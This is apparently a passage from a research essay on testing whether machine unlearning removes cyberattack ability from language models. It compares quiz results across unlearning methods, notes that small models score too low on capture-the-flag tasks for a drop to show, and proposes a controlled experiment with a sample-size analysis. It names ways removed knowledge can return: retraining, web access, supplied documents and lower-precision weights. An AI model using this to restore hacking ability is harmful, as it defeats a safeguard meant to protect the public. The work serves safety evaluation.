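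About 26,000 easy questions cover one technique each, and 8,000 hard ones describe a scenario and draw on about two techniques each. Another 2,000 cover ordinary computer science, to check for side effects. GPT-4o wrote the questions and seven doctoral students checked them. The forget set consists of published reports on real attackers.

Lang and colleagues borrowed their scoring from education research, where it serves to work out which topics a student has mastered. They treated each saved checkpoint as a student. The predicted chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

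$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \sigma\big(f\big((\theta_i - \beta_j)\odot Q_j\big)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ lists the model's mastery of each domain, $\beta_j$ lists the question's difficulty and $Q_j$ marks the domains that the question tests. The function $f$ rises with mastery, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Fitting this to all the answers gives an estimate of mastery for every domain.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B under eight treatments. Two of the methods appear alone and with two kinds of protection for general ability. The protections are further training on the retain set and a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on hacking text and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. All columns are percentages except fluency, which runs from 1 to 10.

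| Version | Attack questions | Average mastery | Computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 5.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 28.6 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 16.8 | 21.1 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 4.0 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 56.3 | 53.9 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 29.8 | 40.0 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 50.1 | 48.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 5.2 |
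| NPO, drift penalty | 57.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 5.4 |
| Task vector | 56.5 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 34.2 | 1.0 |

Only gradient ascent with retain training removed most of the attack knowledge and kept the model usable, but it cut the computer science score by nearly half. On Mistral-7B, it also lowered MMLU to 22.7%. Although RMU does very well on WMDP-Cyber, it barely changed Llama's score in this test and lowered Mistral's only from 58.9% to 48.9%. Lang and colleagues reused settings that Li and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr-7B, so poor tuning probably explains some of these results.

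The two lowest scores are well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain them. Those models may have kept choosing a letter that was rarely right, or they may have identified the right answers and avoided them.

Mastery varied by domain, which the overall figure doesn't show. After gradient ascent with retain training, Llama had lost the most knowledge about command and control, which means directing hacked machines from outside, but it still knew a fair amount about collecting data from them. NPO with retain training left knowledge of reconnaissance largely intact. These differences could matter for an attack that needs every stage. Suppose an agent completes each of five stages 80% of the time. Cutting one stage to 20% leaves it with an 8% chance of finishing the attack. Spreading the same total reduction evenly, so that every stage drops to 68%, leaves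 it with a 15% chance. An agent that can find a way around the weakened stage would lose less.

UNCD-Cyber is still a written test, and the model never issues a command. Even for the hard scenarios, the software picks out the model's answer as it does for WMDP-Cyber. The mastery estimates come from those same answers, and their average has a correlation of 0.93 with plain accuracy.

A quiz can overstate the danger that remains after unlearning as well as understate it. Five of the eight unlearned Llama models scored about 1, the lowest possible mark, for fluency in conversation, yet three of those five still answered more than 56% of the attack questions correctly. Judged by the quiz, those three had kept nearly all their knowledge of hacking, but a model that can't write a coherent reply would almost certainly fail as an agent.

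### The floor problem

Researchers could already run agents on unlearned models, but most of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Models of that size complete few attacks even before unlearning, so their success rates have little room to fall. *AgentLSD* (2026), which studies how agents cope with misleading clues in security tasks, had the same problem. It included challenges that no agent solved even before the researchers added misleading clues.

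*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports small open models' scores on hands-on tasks, with one attempt per task. The tasks come from InterCode CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF (from a university competition) and Cybench (40 professional-level tasks).

| Model | InterCode CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

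On Cybench, Qwen3-8B solved two tasks. If unlearning halved its ability, it would solve one, and that drop could not be distinguished from chance. Detecting a fall in the solve rate from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 tasks for each version of the model. The models of 2024 did even worse. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) found that the LLaMA and Mixtral models it tested solved nothing, and Li and colleagues had used a Mixtral model for some of their original RMU results.

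The floor is much less of an obstacle on easy tasks. About 75 tasks per model version would be enough to detect a halving of Qwen3-8B's InterCode score, from 41.8% to 20.9%, and InterCode has roughly 90 usable tasks. A university group could therefore run a small before-and-after test on a model it already knows how to unlearn. The result would apply only to beginners' puzzles, but it would be more informative about attacks than another quiz score.

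Larger open models score high enough on harder tasks for a drop after unlearning to be measurable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 of the 40 Cybench tasks within ten tries and Qwen3-Coder solved 10. Giving partial credit also makes a drop easier to detect in weaker models. *CT0* (2026), a paper on models built for security work, scores agents on the smaller steps within Cybench tasks. Even a general model with 4 billion parameters scored 7.6% on these steps, while a specialised one with 800 billion scored 56.1%. The strongest open models now score high enough for a drop to be measurable on almost any test, since Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

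### An experiment that could settle it

A sound test would start with a capable open model that solves about half of the chosen tasks, so that its score can move in either direction. Researchers would compare three versions of it:

- the original model
- a version unlearned on hacking text
- a control version that has had the same treatment with harmless text

The control is needed because unlearning can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to hacking. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, includes two editing methods that broke a Llama agent in every run. Its forget-set scores dropped to zero or nearly so, which would look like perfect forgetting to anyone who checked nothing else. If $S$ is the share of attacks that a version completes, the effect of removing cyber knowledge in particular is

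$$E = S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{cyber}},$$

and the difference between the original and the control measures general damage.

Harmless text on a technical subject that the attacks rarely involve, such as computer graphics, would make a fairer control than text about cooking. Nothing in a terminal session would trigger an RMU-style disturbance in a model that had unlearned cooking, so the control would perform misleadingly well.

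Each version would attempt the attacks under all eight combinations of three conditions: with or without web access, with or without a supplied folder of manuals and vulnerability notices, and before or after a fixed amount of retraining. The folder should contain no solutions, and the researchers would have to block access to any published online. They should also check how the model achieved each success. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) does this by having two models from different companies examine the records of the runs.

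Retraining could reasonably start with the eight hours on one H100 that Wei and colleagues allowed, though a larger model would need more. All three versions must get the same retraining, because training on hacking examples also improves an intact model. In *Cyber-Zero*, such training raised Qwen3-8B's InterCode score from 41.8% to 64.8%.

A model that regains little knowledge during relearning has not necessarily lost it permanently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave many unlearned checkpoints the same relearning budget. The checkpoints that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost little, and three Llama checkpoints that unlearning had severely damaged regained at most 1.2 points.

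Researchers should test the weights in the form that people will run. Developers often train at high precision and then round the weights to save space, which can erase small changes. In one of Proud and Fram's gentlest Perl attacks, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when they evaluated the model at the lower precision.

The test would also include ordinary programming tasks, to show whether unlearning reduces only attack ability or coding ability as well. Strong coding doesn't always come with strong attack ability, at least in small models. *Cyber-Zero* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained heavily on software engineering solved 34.1% of InterCode, half the score of a general model of the same size and family. Tasks in which the agent fixes flaws would measure how much unlearning hurts defenders.

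Finally, every version should be tested on WMDP-Cyber. Saving checkpoints throughout the unlearning and testing each on both the quiz and the attack tasks would help, because Perl performance collapsed so abruptly that, in a single before-and-after comparison, the unlearned model could fall on either side of the drop. Enough checkpoints would show whether lower quiz scores go with fewer completed attacks.

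| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The cyber-unlearned version completes far fewer attacks than the control in every condition, and programming holds up | Unlearning protects even open models |
| The gap is large, but retraining closes it | Unlearning protects hosted models only |
| The gap is large without help, but web access or documents close it | The sceptics' view that agents can replace missing facts |
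| The quiz score falls to about 25%, but attacks hardly change | The sceptics' view that a low score shows little |
| The control loses as many attacks as the cyber-unlearned version | Neither side, because the method simply damages the model |
| Attacks, programming and repair all fall together in the cyber-unlearned version, but not in the control | Access control, because removal hurts defenders as well |

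Testing the view that removal belongs in training requires a fourth version of the model, trained from the start without the hacking text. If that version stayed weak at hacking after retraining and the unlearned one regained its ability, data removal would be the better choice for open models. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", recommends this kind of reference model and tests of abilities beyond the forget set.

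A reference model would also show when unlearning goes too far. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that unlearned models assigned far lower probabilities to correct answers than a matched model that had never learned them.

### How many attacks the test would need

Moonshot's two scores, 90.5% with security material in training and 81.0% without it, are a useful example of a difference that a good test should be able to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version attempts its own separate set of tasks, the number required per version is

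$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.905(0.095) + 0.81(0.19)\big]}{(0.905 - 0.81)^2} \approx 208.$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the false-alarm risk and the chance of detection.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce this a good deal, because only the tasks on which they differ carry information. Let $b$ be the share that only the original solves and $c$ the share that only the unlearned version solves. Then

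$$n \approx \frac{\big[1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\,\big]^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

| Only the original solves | Only the unlearned version solves | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0% | 80 |
| 11.5% | 2% | 115 |
| 14.5% | 5% | 167 |
| 17.2% | 7.7% | 214 |

In the last row, one version's success on a task doesn't help predict the other's, so testing both on the same tasks doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. The middle rows are more realistic because the same tasks should usually be hard for two versions of one model.

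*Cybench* (2024) has only 40 tasks, too few even in the best case, but researchers can pool test sets. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* combines four sets, totaling 240 challenges, and caps spending at $3 per attempt. At that cap, testing three versions in eight conditions, with one attempt at each challenge, would cost at most about $17,000, excluding unlearning and retraining. The tasks must also be reasonably independent. A model that understands a browser engine may be able to exploit many of its flaws, so forty flaws in one engine provide less evidence than forty in different programs.

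Researchers would need about twice as many tasks to test whether web access shrinks the gap as to detect a single gap of the same size, because they have to compare two gaps. They would also want several unlearning runs, since Proud and Fram's runs with identical settings often ended differently.

The sceptics' prediction is the hardest to confirm, because failing to find a drop doesn't prove that there was none. If each version of the model attempts its own set of 240 tasks and succeeds on about half, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about nine percentage points either way. Narrowing it to three points would take around 2,100 tasks per version, or about 640 if both versions attempt the same tasks and their results differ on 15% of them. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known software flaws, which is enough for the shared-task test.
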